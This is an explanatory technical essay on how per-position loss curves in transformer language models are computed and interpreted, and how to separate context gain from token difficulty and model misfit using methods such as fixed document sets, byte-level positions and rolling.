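# Loss by token position as evidence that transformers use earlier context

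## Why a falling loss curve has more than one explanation

A language model takes a sequence of tokens, which are mostly common words and fragments of rarer ones, and assigns a probability to each token that could come next. Nearly all current language models are transformers, neural networks in which the prediction at each point can draw on every earlier token in the input. Developers train them by next-token prediction, feeding in text from a large corpus and adjusting the model's parameters so that it assigns more probability to the token that actually came next. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and its 16.2 billion words of web text came to 22.9 billion tokens, about 1.4 per word.

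The context window is the most text a model can take in at once. It was 1,024 tokens for most of the models that Kaplan and colleagues trained. The open models in Lufkin, Dawes and Krishnamurthy (2026), *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language*, accept about 128,000 or 262,000 tokens.

The loss on a prediction is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Because the formula uses the natural logarithm, loss is measured in nats (one bit is 0.693 nats). A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, and a probability of 0.05 gives a loss of 3.00. Perplexity is the exponential of the mean loss, so a mean loss of 3.00 nats is a perplexity of about 20, the same as guessing among 20 equally likely tokens.

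Averaging the loss over a whole input hides where in the input the model does well. The per-position loss L(i) keeps the positions apart. Run the model over M sequences, take the loss at position i in each of them, and average:

L(i) = (1/M) Σⱼ −ln pⱼ(i)

Here pⱼ(i) is the probability that the model gave to the correct token at position i of sequence j. Position i has exactly i tokens before it, so the first token is at position 0. In *Forgetting Transformer*, Lin, He and colleagues (2025) use L(i) as their main measure of how well a model handles long inputs, and they warn against judging this from a perplexity curve. Perplexity up to a given length is the exponential of a running average of L(i), and that average keeps falling long after L(i) has levelled off.

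### Three reasons why the loss could fall

L(i) typically drops fast at first and then more slowly as i increases. Kaplan and colleagues fitted a power law to this curve, and Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, found that loss was roughly 0.4 nats lower at the 500th token than at the 50th. The usual interpretation is that the model uses earlier text to predict later tokens. Olsson and colleagues describe later tokens as "easier to predict", but this could be true for two different reasons. The model may be using the additional context, or later tokens may be of a kind that would be easier to predict even without it.

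The claim that the model has more context to use is about context gain, which is how much the loss on the same tokens falls when the model gets more preceding text. There is good reason to expect some gain. Olsson and colleagues give the example of the opening paragraph of a Harry Potter novel, where the family name "Dursley" is several tokens long and appears repeatedly. A model that can copy from earlier text can predict the name much more easily after its first appearance. The idea predates transformers. Lufkin and colleagues describe a 1951 experiment by Claude Shannon in which people guessed the next letter of an English text, and their uncertainty kept shrinking until they had seen about a hundred letters.

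Information theory sets a lower bound on the loss. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) state in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* that the average loss of a model with n preceding tokens cannot go below the conditional entropy, which is the uncertainty about the next token that remains for someone who knows those n tokens and the true statistics of the text. This bound falls as n grows, but it is an average, so extra text can still make some individual predictions worse. In one paragraph of Harry Potter, "Mrs" is followed twice by "Dursley" and then by "Potter", and models that had learned to copy did worse on that "Potter" than they had before they learned to copy.

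The competing explanation is token difficulty: tokens in one part of a document may be harder to predict than tokens in another, even with the same amount of visible context. A news story opens with a headline and many new names, a web page may open with a menu that appears on many other pages, and a scientific article ends with a list of references. If later parts of documents contain more predictable text, L(i) will fall even for a model that uses only the last few words.

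Later words could just as well be harder to predict from their immediate surroundings. Genzel and Charniak (2002), in *Entropy Rate Constancy in Text*, proposed that text carries information at a constant rate. If that were exactly true for a reader who remembers the whole document, later words would have to be harder to predict from nearby words alone, to offset the growing help from memory. Their evidence came from n-gram models, which predict from the last few words. Verma, Tomlin and Klein (2023), in *Revisiting Entropy Rate Constancy in Text*, repeated the test with neural models and found no clear support for the principle, so we should not assume in advance that later words are either harder or easier.

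Some of the most direct recent evidence on whether difficulty varies with position comes from Lufkin and colleagues, who picked spans 25, 50 and 75% of the way through 500 historical books and 500 scientific documents and scored each span with varying amounts of preceding text. The three curves nearly coincide, so tokens at the three positions were about equally hard to predict given equal context. But the texts run to about 131,000 tokens, which puts even the 25% mark some 30,000 tokens in. The study therefore doesn't show whether tokens 50 and 500 of a document are equally hard.

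The remaining explanation is model misfit, the part of the loss that a better model with the same context would avoid, which can vary by position. Kaplan and colleagues trained some models on inputs of only 8 tokens, and on very early tokens even modestly sized ones could beat their largest model trained on inputs of 1,024. The large model's loss at those positions was therefore higher than it needed to be. They suggest that a model trained only on short inputs can use all of its capacity for them. A model with this kind of weakness shows a steeper curve because its loss starts higher. Kaplan and colleagues did not claim to know what produces their power law, and they name both correlations in language and a general feature of architecture and optimization as candidates.

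### Splitting the fall into difficulty and context

To separate a token's position in its document from the amount of context the model sees, let ℓ(d, c) be the mean loss on tokens at position d when the model sees only the c tokens before each one. A token at position d has only d predecessors in its document, so c cannot exceed d.

Now take test sequences that each begin at the start of a document. The token at position i of the input is then also at place i of the document, and the model sees all i of its predecessors:

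L(i) = ℓ(i, i)

This is the whole difficulty in one line. Moving right along the curve raises the place and the amount of context together, by the same amount, and no analysis of the curve alone can pull them apart. A finer curve or a larger test set doesn't help. (The identity fails when the evaluator cuts sequences out of running text at arbitrary points, because position 50 of the input may then be place 9,000 of a document.)

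What does help is one additional measurement. For two places a and b, with a smaller than b, add and subtract ℓ(b, a), the loss on the late tokens when the model gets only as much context as the early tokens had:

L(a) − L(b) = [ℓ(a, a) − ℓ(b, a)] + [ℓ(b, a) − ℓ(b, b)]

The difference ℓ(a, a) − ℓ(b, a) measures token difficulty, because the predicted tokens differ while the context length is a in both terms. In ℓ(b, a) − ℓ(b, b), the predicted tokens are the same and the context length grows from a to b, so this difference is the context gain.

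Some invented numbers show how this plays out for a = 50 and b = 500.

| | 50 tokens visible | 500 tokens visible |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens at place 50 | 3.10 | does not exist |
| Tokens at place 500 | 3.18 | 2.70 |

The curve shows only the losses 3.10 and 2.70, a fall of 0.40 nats. The difficulty bracket is 3.10 − 3.18 = −0.08, so with 50 tokens of context, the later tokens are slightly harder to predict. The context bracket is 3.18 − 2.70 = 0.48. The raw curve therefore understates how much the additional 450 tokens help the model, because the harder text offsets some of the improvement. The additional tokens multiply the geometric average probability on the right token by about 1.62, whereas the raw curve would give 1.49.

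If the 3.18 were 2.80 and everything else stayed the same, the curve would be identical, but 0.30 of its 0.40 fall would come from difficulty and only 0.10 from context.

Because one cell in the table is empty, the two changes can be made in only one order. A careful analyst would normally try both orders, since the answers can differ. The other order would give the early tokens more context first and then move to the later tokens. This requires ℓ(50, 500), which doesn't exist because a token at position 50 doesn't have 500 predecessors. An evaluator could put another document before the token, but that would measure something different, since the added text is unrelated to it.

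This limits how far each result generalizes. The context gain describes the late tokens, and there is no way to check whether the early ones would have gained as much. The difficulty term holds at *a* tokens of context and may differ at another amount. In Lufkin and colleagues' scientific documents, for example, spans at the very end have a slightly higher loss than the others when the model sees little context, perhaps because of reference lists and appendices, but the difference disappears once the model sees a few thousand bytes. An evaluator would therefore be right to report that the endings are harder at a short context and no different at a long one.

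### Where misfit enters

The split is exact arithmetic, so it holds for any model, good or bad. That also means that each bracket inherits the model's faults. Write every loss as a sum,

ℓ(d, c) = h(d, c) + m(d, c)

where h is the loss of an ideal predictor that receives the same c tokens and m is the misfit, which is never negative. The brackets become

difficulty: [h(a, a) − h(b, a)] + [m(a, a) − m(b, a)]

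context: [h(b, a) − h(b, b)] + [m(b, a) − m(b, b)]

Suppose the model is poor on short inputs, whatever text they hold. This raises m(a, a) and m(b, a) by about the same amount, so it cancels in the difficulty bracket. It does not cancel in the context bracket, where it is counted as context gain. In the invented example, imagine a better model that scores 3.00 and 3.08 with 50 tokens visible and the same 2.70 with 500. Difficulty is still −0.08, but the context gain is 0.38. The other 0.10 in the original 0.48 came from the weaker model's poor handling of short inputs. How much this matters at position 50 is unknown, because the comparison with 8-token models covers only the first few positions.

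Conversely, if a model fails to use distant text, its m(b, b) is large and the context bracket is smaller than the text would allow. Lin and colleagues trained several recurrent models, which compress everything they have read into a fixed-size memory, on the same data as their transformers. The recurrent models' loss began to flatten around 5,000 tokens and levelled off after 10,000, while the transformers' loss kept falling through the full training length of 16,384. The distant text evidently contained useful information, so a flat stretch in a single model's curve is weak evidence that distant context is useless.

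The middle term, m(b, a), is the easiest to overlook. To measure ℓ(500, 50), the evaluator gives the model an input that starts in the middle of a document, possibly in the middle of a sentence. If the model's training inputs nearly always began at the start of a document, this kind of input is unfamiliar and the measured loss will be too high. That error lowers the difficulty bracket and raises the context bracket by the same amount, so the total doesn't change and the curve can't reveal the error. The risk should be smaller for models trained the way Cagnetta and colleagues describe, on windows cut from a long chain of joined documents, because many of those windows start partway through a document.

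Misfit can also make one model look better than another at using context. In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) compared an ordinary transformer of 3 billion parameters with a "grown" one, which starts training with few layers and duplicates them along the way, and a "looped" one, which applies the same block of layers twice. They measured the drop in loss by subtracting the mean loss at positions 490 to 510 from the mean loss at positions 40 to 60. The grown and looped models both had a larger drop than the ordinary one, but they also had a higher loss early on. The grown model matched the ordinary one only around position 1,000, and the looped model never did. All three models ran on the same documents, so they share the same ideal loss h, and their drops can differ only through the misfit m. The additional drop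 is therefore the amount by which the grown and looped models' excess misfit, relative to the ordinary model, shrinks between position 50 and position 500. Kapl and colleagues have separate evidence that these models rely more on copying from context, and they may well be right, but the models could show the same drop if they were merely worse at the start.

Olsson and colleagues found a similar effect when they removed attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier positions to later ones, from small models one at a time. For most of the heads that do not specialize in copying, removing the head made the drop in loss larger. Their explanation is that some tokens can be predicted from either general knowledge of the language or the preceding text, so a model that has lost some of that knowledge has more to gain from the text.

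One partial check on misfit is to compare a model's actual loss with the average loss it would have if its own probabilities were correct. Lufkin and colleagues found that the actual loss was between 0 and 4% above this figure at every context length from 16 tokens to about 100 kilobytes, which is evidence against overconfidence as the source of the trend. The check can't show that misfit is small, because a very poor model can also pass it. For example, a model that ignored its input and always assigned each token a probability equal to its overall frequency would pass on average.

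### Which measurement estimates which term

ℓ(a, a) and ℓ(b, b) come straight from the curve, provided that the sequences start where documents start. ℓ(b, a) takes a second run with truncation, which means deleting the earliest b − a tokens and predicting the same tokens again. Lufkin and colleagues do this with a fresh input for every context length, and *Black-box language model explanation by context length probing* (2022) tracks the loss on individual tokens as the context grows. Barenholtz (2026), in *A scaling law of contextual persistence in human language*, sets a stricter standard, counting only the improvement beyond what the same words give in scrambled order.

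Token difficulty can also be estimated with a short-context predictor, such as a trigram model, which sees only the previous two tokens. It can't use distant context, so if its loss changes from one part of a document to another, the cause is the text or the predictor's own misfit. Evaluators can instead remove the effect of difficulty by rolling, which applies a random circular shift to each sequence so that every position gets the same mix of early and late text.

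We can't measure misfit directly because nobody knows h for natural text. Instead, we can use a stronger model to score the same tokens with the same context. Any loss the stronger model avoids was misfit in the weaker one, but this comparison can't detect misfit that both models share.

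## Computing the loss at each position without distorting it

To draw the curve L(i), an evaluator chooses documents, cuts them into sequences, runs the model, stores the loss on every token, averages the losses by position, smooths the result and computes confidence intervals by resampling documents. Most of these steps can create or hide a slope for reasons unrelated to how the model uses context. A distorted curve usually looks ordinary, so the mistake is hard to spot afterwards.

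### Choosing documents that all reach the last position

Documents differ in length. If an evaluator averages the loss at each position over all the documents that reach it, the average at position 5,000 covers fewer documents than the average at position 500, and possibly documents of a different kind. Suppose half the documents in a test set have a loss of 3.2 nats throughout and end at 1,000 tokens, while the other half have a loss of 1.5 nats and run to 8,000 tokens. The average loss is 2.35 nats for the first 1,000 tokens and 1.5 nats after that. This drop of 0.85 nats appears even though no document became easier to predict as the model read further into it.

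A changing mix of documents can also hide a real gain. Suppose half the documents end at 1,000 tokens and have a loss of 2.0, while the loss on the longer half starts at 3.0 and falls to 2.5 after 1,000 tokens. The pooled loss is 2.5 both before and after that point, even though the model improved by half a nat on every long document.

To separate the two effects, write A(i) for the average loss at position i over all documents that reach i, and B(i) for the average at i over only those documents that go on to reach a later position b. At b itself the two averages are equal, so for an earlier position a

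A(a) − A(b) = [A(a) − B(a)] + [B(a) − B(b)]

The term A(a) − B(a) comes entirely from the change in documents, and B(a) − B(b) is the fall in loss within documents that reach both positions. For the flat curve above, these terms are −0.5 and +0.5.

An evaluator can solve this problem by fixing the set of documents in advance, keeping only those that reach the last position on the plot and cutting them all off there. A and B are then the same at every position. Lin and colleagues avoided the problem by using about 33,000 validation sequences, all 65,536 tokens long. However, the result describes only long documents, which may be rare in some collections. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) measures how well models predict short texts using the validation part of C4, a collection of web pages, because it contains many short documents, and uses a set of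 government reports for long texts. An evaluator who wants to cover both kinds can draw one curve for each range of document lengths, using a fixed set of documents for each curve.

### Tokens, bytes and the case of Uncheatable Eval

Position 8,000 corresponds to different amounts of text for different models, because each model family has its own tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. *Uncheatable Eval* (Tan, Li and Shen, 2026) tested 80 models on newly published text. On English fiction, the tokenizers averaged between 3.8 and 4.5 bytes per token (a plain English letter takes one byte). On encyclopedia articles in other languages, the range was 1.9 to 4.2, so the 1,000th token could be about 1,900 bytes into the text for one model and about 4,200 for another.

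The tokenizer also changes the height of the curve. Suppose two models have the same total loss of 2,000 nats on an article. If one splits the article into 1,000 tokens and the other into 800, their average losses are 2.0 and 2.5 nats per token. The second model's curve is half a nat higher on average, even though both models predict the article equally well.

Tan and colleagues get around this by measuring position in bytes. They divide the loss on each token by the number of bytes in it and give every one of those bytes an equal share. The score at byte i is

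CR(i) = (100 / (8 ln 2)) · (1/Nᵢ) Σ (loss on the token containing byte i) / (bytes in that token)

where the sum runs over the Nᵢ documents that reach byte i. CR stands for compression rate. It is the percentage of its original size that the text would take up if an ideal compressor used the model's probabilities, and one percentage point is about 0.055 nats per byte. Spreading a token's loss evenly blurs the curve by a few bytes, which is harmless on a scale of kilobytes.

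Measuring loss per byte puts the models on one scale, but the score still depends on both the model and its tokenizer. On the non-English encyclopedia articles, after accounting for model size, models whose tokenizers fit more bytes into each token also tended to compress better (a rank correlation of −0.53). For the scientific categories, the same correlation was between 0.00 and 0.23.

To study long documents, Tan and colleagues ran 54 models on 500 papers from each of four categories (computer science, mathematics, physics and other sciences), keeping up to 32 KiB of each paper (32,768 bytes, or roughly 7,600 tokens). They left out the first KiB, where the models have little context, and averaged the loss over the rest in five intervals, each twice as long as the one before. They then fitted a straight line to the five averages against the logarithm of position. They compared three models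 of similar size more closely: Qwen3 (a transformer), RWKV7 (a recurrent model) and Falcon-H1 (a hybrid of the two designs).

| Model | Change in CR per doubling of position | Total fall in CR | Gap to Qwen3 at 1–2 KiB | Gap to Qwen3 at 16–32 KiB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base | −0.426 | 1.700 | 0 | 0 |
| Falcon-H1-7B | −0.454 | 1.807 | +0.025 | −0.082 |
| RWKV7-G1J-7.2B | −0.314 | 1.266 | −0.067 | +0.367 |

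All figures are in percentage points, and a positive gap means worse compression than Qwen3. Qwen3's total fall equals about 0.4 nats per token.

Some of that fall may not be due to context, because reporting the count Nᵢ doesn't keep the set of papers fixed. All four categories contain papers that reach 32 KiB, but shorter papers drop out of the average before then. When Tan and colleagues pool the categories, they weight each one by the number of its papers that reach a given byte, so the mix of subjects can also change with position. Mathematics papers compress better than computer science papers (6.15% against 7.22% for Qwen3 in the main evaluation, which used shorter extracts). If they also run longer, the changing mix alone would make the pooled curve slope downward.

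The comparison between models is more reliable. All the models are scored on the same papers at every byte, so a shift towards easier papers largely cancels when we subtract one model's curve from another's. It wouldn't cancel if RWKV7 were worse on long papers in general, including on their opening pages. But the three slopes rank the same way in all four categories, so a shift between subjects can't be the cause of the ranking. The amount of context in training also seems to matter. Between the early and late intervals, older RWKV7 models trained on inputs of 4,096 tokens lost 0.41 to 0.65 points relative to Qwen3, and newer ones trained on inputs of 16,384 tokens lost 0.33 to 0.55.

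Anyone with the stored losses could settle the question about the absolute slopes by averaging again over only the papers that reach 32 KiB, with no further model runs.

### Cutting documents into sequences

When a document is longer than the model's context window, the method that takes the least compute is to cut it into consecutive blocks and run the model on each block separately. A token at the start of a block then has almost no context, even if it is 9,000 tokens into its document. Press, Smith and Lewis (2020), in *Shortformer*, call this the "early token curse". About 94% of tokens have at least 64 tokens before them in blocks of 1,024, but only half do in blocks of 128.

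The effect of this on the curve depends on the horizontal axis. If the evaluator plots loss against position in the document, the loss jumps at every block boundary and then falls again, in a sawtooth pattern. A token in a 1,024-token block has at most 1,023 visible predecessors, so the curve leaves out any benefit from more distant text, and smoothing it makes it look as if the model gains nothing after the first block. If the evaluator plots loss against position within the block instead, the axis correctly shows the amount of visible context, but L(i) is no longer ℓ(i, i).

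The standard correction for an overall score is a sliding window. The evaluator moves a window of W tokens forward S tokens at a time and keeps only the losses on the S new tokens, so every token after the first window is predicted from at least W − S earlier tokens. Press and colleagues trained separate models on Wikipedia text with input lengths from 32 to 3,072 tokens and scored each model with and without a sliding window.

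| Input length | Perplexity, separate blocks | Perplexity, window moved one token at a time |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 23.81 | 19.76 |
| 1,024 | 19.11 | 17.97 |
| 3,072 | 18.65 | 17.92 |

Under block evaluation, going from 1,024 to 3,072 tokens appears to lower perplexity by 0.46 points. With the sliding window it lowers perplexity by 0.05, so most of the apparent benefit came from having fewer tokens near the start of a block. The sliding window is much slower, however. The 3,072-token model processed about 14,700 tokens per second in blocks and 5 per second with the window. Moving the window 512 tokens at a time gave the same perplexity at 2,500 tokens per second.

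A sliding window is unsuitable for measuring L(i) because it gives nearly every token about the same amount of context, and L(i) is supposed to show how loss changes as context grows. The safest choice is one sequence per document, starting at the document's beginning and stopping at the model's limit. An evaluator who does use a window should state the range of context it gives. *Competing Learning in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) describes a short-context run with a nominal 4,096 tokens of context and a step of 1,024, in which the tokens had between 4,096 and 5,119 predecessors.

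Short documents raise the opposite problem. To avoid wasting space, developers often use packing, which joins several documents into one sequence. The position in the sequence then no longer tells us how much of the same document the model can see. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Long-Context Supervision Actually Go?*, define the effective left context of a token as

e(i) = i − s(i)

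where s(i) is the position at which the token's own document starts. If a document starts at position 12,000, its token at position 12,050 has an effective left context of 50. With document-boundary masking, which stops the model from looking across documents, those 50 tokens are all it sees. Without masking it sees 12,050 tokens, but 12,000 of them belong to other documents.

The difference is large in practice. Zhu and colleagues measured a training stream packed into sequences of 16,000 tokens (16K) and found that 72.6% of the total loss fell on tokens with less than 4K of effective left context, and 27.4% on tokens with more. If each sequence had held a single document, about three quarters of the tokens would have had at least 4K of context. Their training method, EXACT, gives extra weight to tokens with a long effective context, which raises those tokens' share of the loss from 27.4%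 to 30.3%.

In one of their experiments, they continued training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with different rules for weighting tokens, then tested it on NoLiMa, a benchmark that requires finding information in a long text without matching words as a guide. Weighting late positions in the packed sequence more heavily raised the score by 1.34 points at the lengths used in training. Uniformly boosting tokens with a long effective context raised it by 4.38 points, and random weights of the same total size lowered it slightly. The experiment concerns what a model learns, so it is indirect evidence for an evaluator, but it suggests that packed position is a poor stand-in for usable context.

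In a packed test set, late positions hold a mixture of tokens with long and short effective contexts. If the documents are much shorter than the sequence, the curve drops at the start and then levels off, however well the model can use long documents. Averaging by e(i) instead of i fixes this but brings back the changing document mix, because only long documents have tokens with a large e(i), so the evaluator needs a fixed set of documents here too. If packing cuts a document in two, the second part starts a new sequence, so e(i) correctly counts the visible tokens but understates how far into the document the current token is. The records should include both e(i) and the token's position in the full document.

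### Running the model and storing every loss

Individual losses can't be recovered from averages, so it is worth storing one row for each predicted token, with the document's identifier, the token's position in the document, its effective left context, its byte offset and its loss. The evaluator can then change the document set, bins or units later with little extra work.

Two conventions matter near the start of the curve, where it is steepest. A model's output after reading token i predicts token i + 1, and overlooking this shifts the whole curve by one position. The token at position 0 has nothing before it, so the evaluator has to either leave it out or put a beginning-of-text marker before it, which counts as context even though it isn't text. Either option works if all the models in a comparison are evaluated the same way. *Competing Learning in Hybrid Architectures* uses raw text with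 no added marker or chat formatting.

Evaluators often have to run long sequences through the model in chunks to save memory, and they should check that chunking doesn't change the losses. *Retrieval Capacity of Self-Attention Under Competition* (2026) reports 28 comparisons of chunked and ordinary computation, in which the losses never differed by more than 0.0000006. Those comparisons covered only the first 256 positions, even for longer runs. Anyone making a claim about position 8,000 should run the same check there, because errors in passing information between chunks may not appear earlier.

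### Averaging by position

The evaluator should average losses first and convert to perplexity, if at all, only at the end. If two documents have losses of 2 and 4 nats at some position, the mean loss is 3 nats, which gives a perplexity of 20.1. The mean of the two perplexities is 31.0, because exponentiation gives the harder document far more weight. *Competing Learning in Hybrid Architectures* follows this rule by pooling the losses on 3,920 selected tokens from 49 documents before exponentiating. In *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures*, perplexities calculated on fewer than 10 selected tokens per document were unstable and occasionally became extremely large.

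Many papers plot perplexity over the first l tokens instead of L(i). The running mean behind it is

R(l) = (1/l) [L(0) + L(1) + … + L(l − 1)]

If a model's loss is 3.0 for the first 1,000 tokens and 2.5 from then on, it gains nothing from further context after token 1,000. But R still falls from 3.0 at 1,000 tokens to 2.75 at 2,000 and 2.55 at 10,000, and the corresponding perplexities are 20.1, 15.6 and 12.8. R falls only because the poor early predictions make up a smaller share of the average, which makes the model appear to be still improving at 10,000 tokens.

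A reader who has only the cumulative curve can undo the averaging. The mean loss on the tokens between l₁ and l₂ is

[l₂R(l₂) − l₁R(l₁)] / (l₂ − l₁)

which in the example gives (25,500 − 5,500) / 8,000 = 2.5 for the stretch from 2,000 to 10,000. This requires the same documents at both lengths, and rounding errors in a published curve can swamp the result when l₁ and l₂ are close together.

Block evaluation has the same defect. The average loss over blocks of length l is the running mean R(l) of the curve within a block, so longer blocks lower the score even if that curve has gone flat. *Train Short, Test Long* (2021) reports a clear case. The paper introduced ALiBi, a way of representing token order that lets a model accept longer inputs than it saw in training. A model trained on 512 tokens had a perplexity of 19.73 in blocks of 512 and 18.40 in blocks of 3,072. With a window that moved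 one token at a time, its perplexity was 17.98 with 512 tokens visible and 18.30 with 3,072, so the additional text didn't help, even though the block scores had suggested it did.

If the first 512 tokens of each long block have a perplexity of 19.73 and the remaining 2,560 have 17.98, the whole block should have a perplexity of 18.26. The measured perplexity is slightly worse, at 18.40, so a flat curve is enough to explain the entire improvement.

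### Smoothing without bending the curve

The loss varies widely from token to token because some tokens are much easier to predict than others. If its standard deviation is 3 nats (an assumed figure), an average over 50 documents has a standard error of 0.42 nats at each position, about as large as the drops in loss that evaluators want to detect. With 33,000 sequences, as in the validation set of Lin and colleagues, the standard error would be 0.02 nats. They still smooth their curves with a moving average over 101 tokens.

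A moving average of fixed width works well at position 5,000 but badly at position 50. Suppose the true curve is L(i) = 2.5 + 5/(i + 1), which is 2.60 at position 50. The average over positions 0 to 100 is 2.76, because it includes the very high losses on the first few tokens. A plot smoothed this way overstates both the loss at position 50 and the drop from there to position 500.

Bins that widen with position avoid most of this distortion because they are narrow where the curve is steep. Zhu and colleagues sort effective left contexts into ranges that double in length, such as 8–15, 16–31 and 32–63. Tan and colleagues widen their intervals in the same way, but the last one covers half of all the bytes, so a curve that went flat at 20 KiB would show no visible kink. They also weight each byte in an interval by the number of documents that reach it, so the earlier part of the interval counts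 for more.

### Resampling documents for confidence intervals

The bootstrap gives a confidence interval for the loss at each position. Each sample contains as many documents as the test set, drawn from it at random with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. The entire curve, including the smoothing, is recalculated from each of perhaps 1,000 samples. The middle 95% of the values at a position is the 95% interval for that position.

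The evaluator should resample whole documents because tokens from the same document are not independent. A paper full of unusual notation, for example, is hard to predict at both position 400 and position 450. If the losses in a 101-token bin have an average correlation of r within a document, the standard error of the bin's mean is √(1 + 100r) times what it would be if the tokens were independent. With r at only 0.05, this factor is about 2.4. For the 50 documents above, the standard error would then be 0.10 nats instead of 0.04.

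What to resample depends on the claim. Tan and colleagues resampled models to get an interval for the correlation between compression and scores on a multiple-choice test, because their claim was about models in general. A claim about how a given model behaves on a kind of text requires resampling texts.

A claim that loss falls between positions 50 and 500 also needs an interval for the fall itself, found by calculating L(50) − L(500) in each resample. The separate intervals for the two losses can overlap even when the fall is well established. Suppose 200 documents differ in overall difficulty with a standard deviation of 0.5 nats, and each document's difficulty shifts its whole curve up or down by the same amount. This adds a standard error of 0.035 nats to every point on the average curve but nothing to the difference between two points.

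## Making every position equally difficult on average

Even an accurately computed curve mixes context gain with token difficulty, because later positions hold text from later in the documents. An evaluator can break this link between sequence position and document position by changing the test sequences. The simplest way is to start each sequence at a random place in its document. Rolling breaks the link more thoroughly by shifting a whole sequence by a random amount and moving whatever falls off one end to the other. For example, the eight-token document A B C D E F G H could become D E F G H A B C.

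When each document gets a new random shift, openings, middles and endings appear in the same proportions at position 50 as at position 5,000. Openings may still be harder to predict than endings, but they are equally common at every position, so this difference can't make average loss rise or fall with position.

### The argument from positions 90 and 100

Lin and colleagues rely on this property to interpret their curves. They trained and tested their models on LongCrawl64, a collection of long web documents, and say that its preprocessing rolls the sequences to remove any position bias. They explain that, on rolled text, predicting the token at position 100 from only the 90 tokens before it should be about as hard as predicting the token at position 90 from its full context, which is also 90 tokens. The difficulty bracket in the split of L(90) − L(100) is then zero.

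If L(100) is lower than L(90), the 10 earliest tokens must be helping, because they are the only context the later prediction has that the earlier one lacks. The bigger the drop, the more they help. If the two losses are equal, the 10 tokens contribute nothing, either because they hold nothing useful for this prediction or because the model can't use what they hold. More generally, Lin and colleagues use the slope of the curve at position i to measure how much the text about i tokens back contributes.

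They add in a footnote, without measurements, that difficulty may be fairly uniform even without rolling. Lufkin and colleagues' results support this for the middle of long documents but don't cover openings. Difficulty is unlikely to change much between positions 90 and 100, but without rolling, comparing positions 50 and 16,000 means comparing a document's opening with text far into it.

### Why it works

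Let x₀, …, x_{T−1} be a sequence of T tokens. Choose a shift s at random from 0 to T − 1, each value equally likely and without regard to the text, and define the rolled sequence by

yᵢ = x_{(i + s) mod T}

where "mod T" means that the count wraps round from T − 1 to 0.

If i is at least c, the token at position i and the c tokens before it form a block of c + 1 tokens. The last token comes from place k = (i + s) mod T of the original sequence, and the others come from the c places before k, wrapping round if necessary. For any such i, each of the T possible shifts s gives a different k, so every k has probability 1/T. The block therefore has the same probability distribution whether it ends at position 100 or position 5,000.

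Let H(c) be the lowest mean loss that any predictor could achieve on a token in the rolled text, given the c tokens before it. Because the distribution of blocks is the same everywhere, H(c) is too, and a predictor gains nothing from knowing its position. At position i the predictor has all i earlier tokens, so the best achievable loss there is H(i). This can't rise with i, because a predictor with b tokens could always ignore the oldest ones and do as well as a predictor with a smaller number a. For an ideal predictor, then,

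L(a) − L(b) = H(a) − H(b) ≥ 0

H(a) is also the ideal loss at position b when only the last a tokens are visible. The right-hand side therefore compares predictions of the same tokens with a and with b tokens of context. This is the definition of context gain, with no difficulty term left.

The result differs slightly from the split in the first section because the context gain here is averaged over all places in the sequence, rather than calculated only for tokens at place b.

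### Why loss falls when no position is special

*Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* (Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues, 2025) explains why loss should fall with position even when every position has the same mix of text. The paper considers stationary sources, in which a stretch of a given length has the same distribution wherever it occurs. (Rolling makes a sequence stationary within its own length.) For such a source, conditional entropy sets a lower bound on the loss, and this bound never rises as the context grows. A model that has learned the source well must therefore predict later tokens at least as well as earlier ones, and usually better.

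One of their examples is a source of 0s and 1s that never produces two 1s in a row. Suppose, for illustration, that a 0 and a 1 are equally likely after a 0. Each position then has a one-in-three chance of being a 1, and the best possible loss with no context is 0.637 nats. With the previous symbol visible, the best loss is 0.693 nats when that symbol is a 0, which happens two thirds of the time, and zero when it is a 1, for an average of 0.462 nats. Further context doesn't lower the loss, so the curve drops once, by 0.17 nats, and stays flat. The entire drop is context gain, because every position is equally hard to predict without context.

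The shape of the curve depends on how far back the useful information lies. The curve is flat from the start for tosses of a biased coin, because earlier tosses carry no information about the next one. If the last five symbols contain everything relevant, the curve is flat after five. Riechers and colleagues also describe a source in which the number of 1s between two 0s is always even. An observer who has seen only 1s so far can't tell whether the count is odd or even until the first 0 appears. Longer waits for that 0 are possible but increasingly unlikely, so the loss approaches its limit exponentially without reaching it. When Riechers and colleagues trained transformers on such sources, the models' loss at each position converged on the theoretical curve.

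Ordinary documents are probably closer to another case in the same paper, where each sequence comes from one of several separate sources and the reader has to work out which. In a small example, one source produces text about Harry Potter and the other about Willy Wonka. The early tokens are hard to predict partly because the source is still uncertain. With many possible sources, the uncertainty can take many tokens to resolve, and Riechers and colleagues offer this case as a minimal model of the power-law curves that language models often show. A reader may identify a web page's language within a few words, its subject within a paragraph and its author's habits only after several pages, so we should expect loss to decline slowly even on perfectly rolled text.

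### What rolling leaves in the curve of a real model

A real model's loss on rolled text is L(i) = H(i) + m(i), where m(i) is its misfit at position i. The fall between two positions is then

L(a) − L(b) = [H(a) − H(b)] + [m(a) − m(b)]

Rolling makes every position equally difficult on average, but the curve will still be too steep if the model handles short inputs poorly. Rolling can even make this problem worse for a model trained on sequences that start at the beginning of a document, since nearly all rolled sequences start in the middle of one.

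*Scaling Context Requires Rethinking Attention* (Gelada, Buckman and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the slope can depend on the model. In its experiments on LongCrawl64, the curve became steeper with each increase in training steps, documents per training step, parameters or training input length. H(i) is a property of the text alone, so when two models have different slopes on the same text, the entire difference comes from misfit.

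To test the effect of input length, they compared models trained on longer inputs with models trained on the same tokens cut into blocks of 1,024, so the second group never had a longer context. The shorter blocks gave nearly all of the same improvement, which means that nearly all of it came from having more text in each training step. Without this control, an evaluator might have credited the steeper curve to practice with long contexts.

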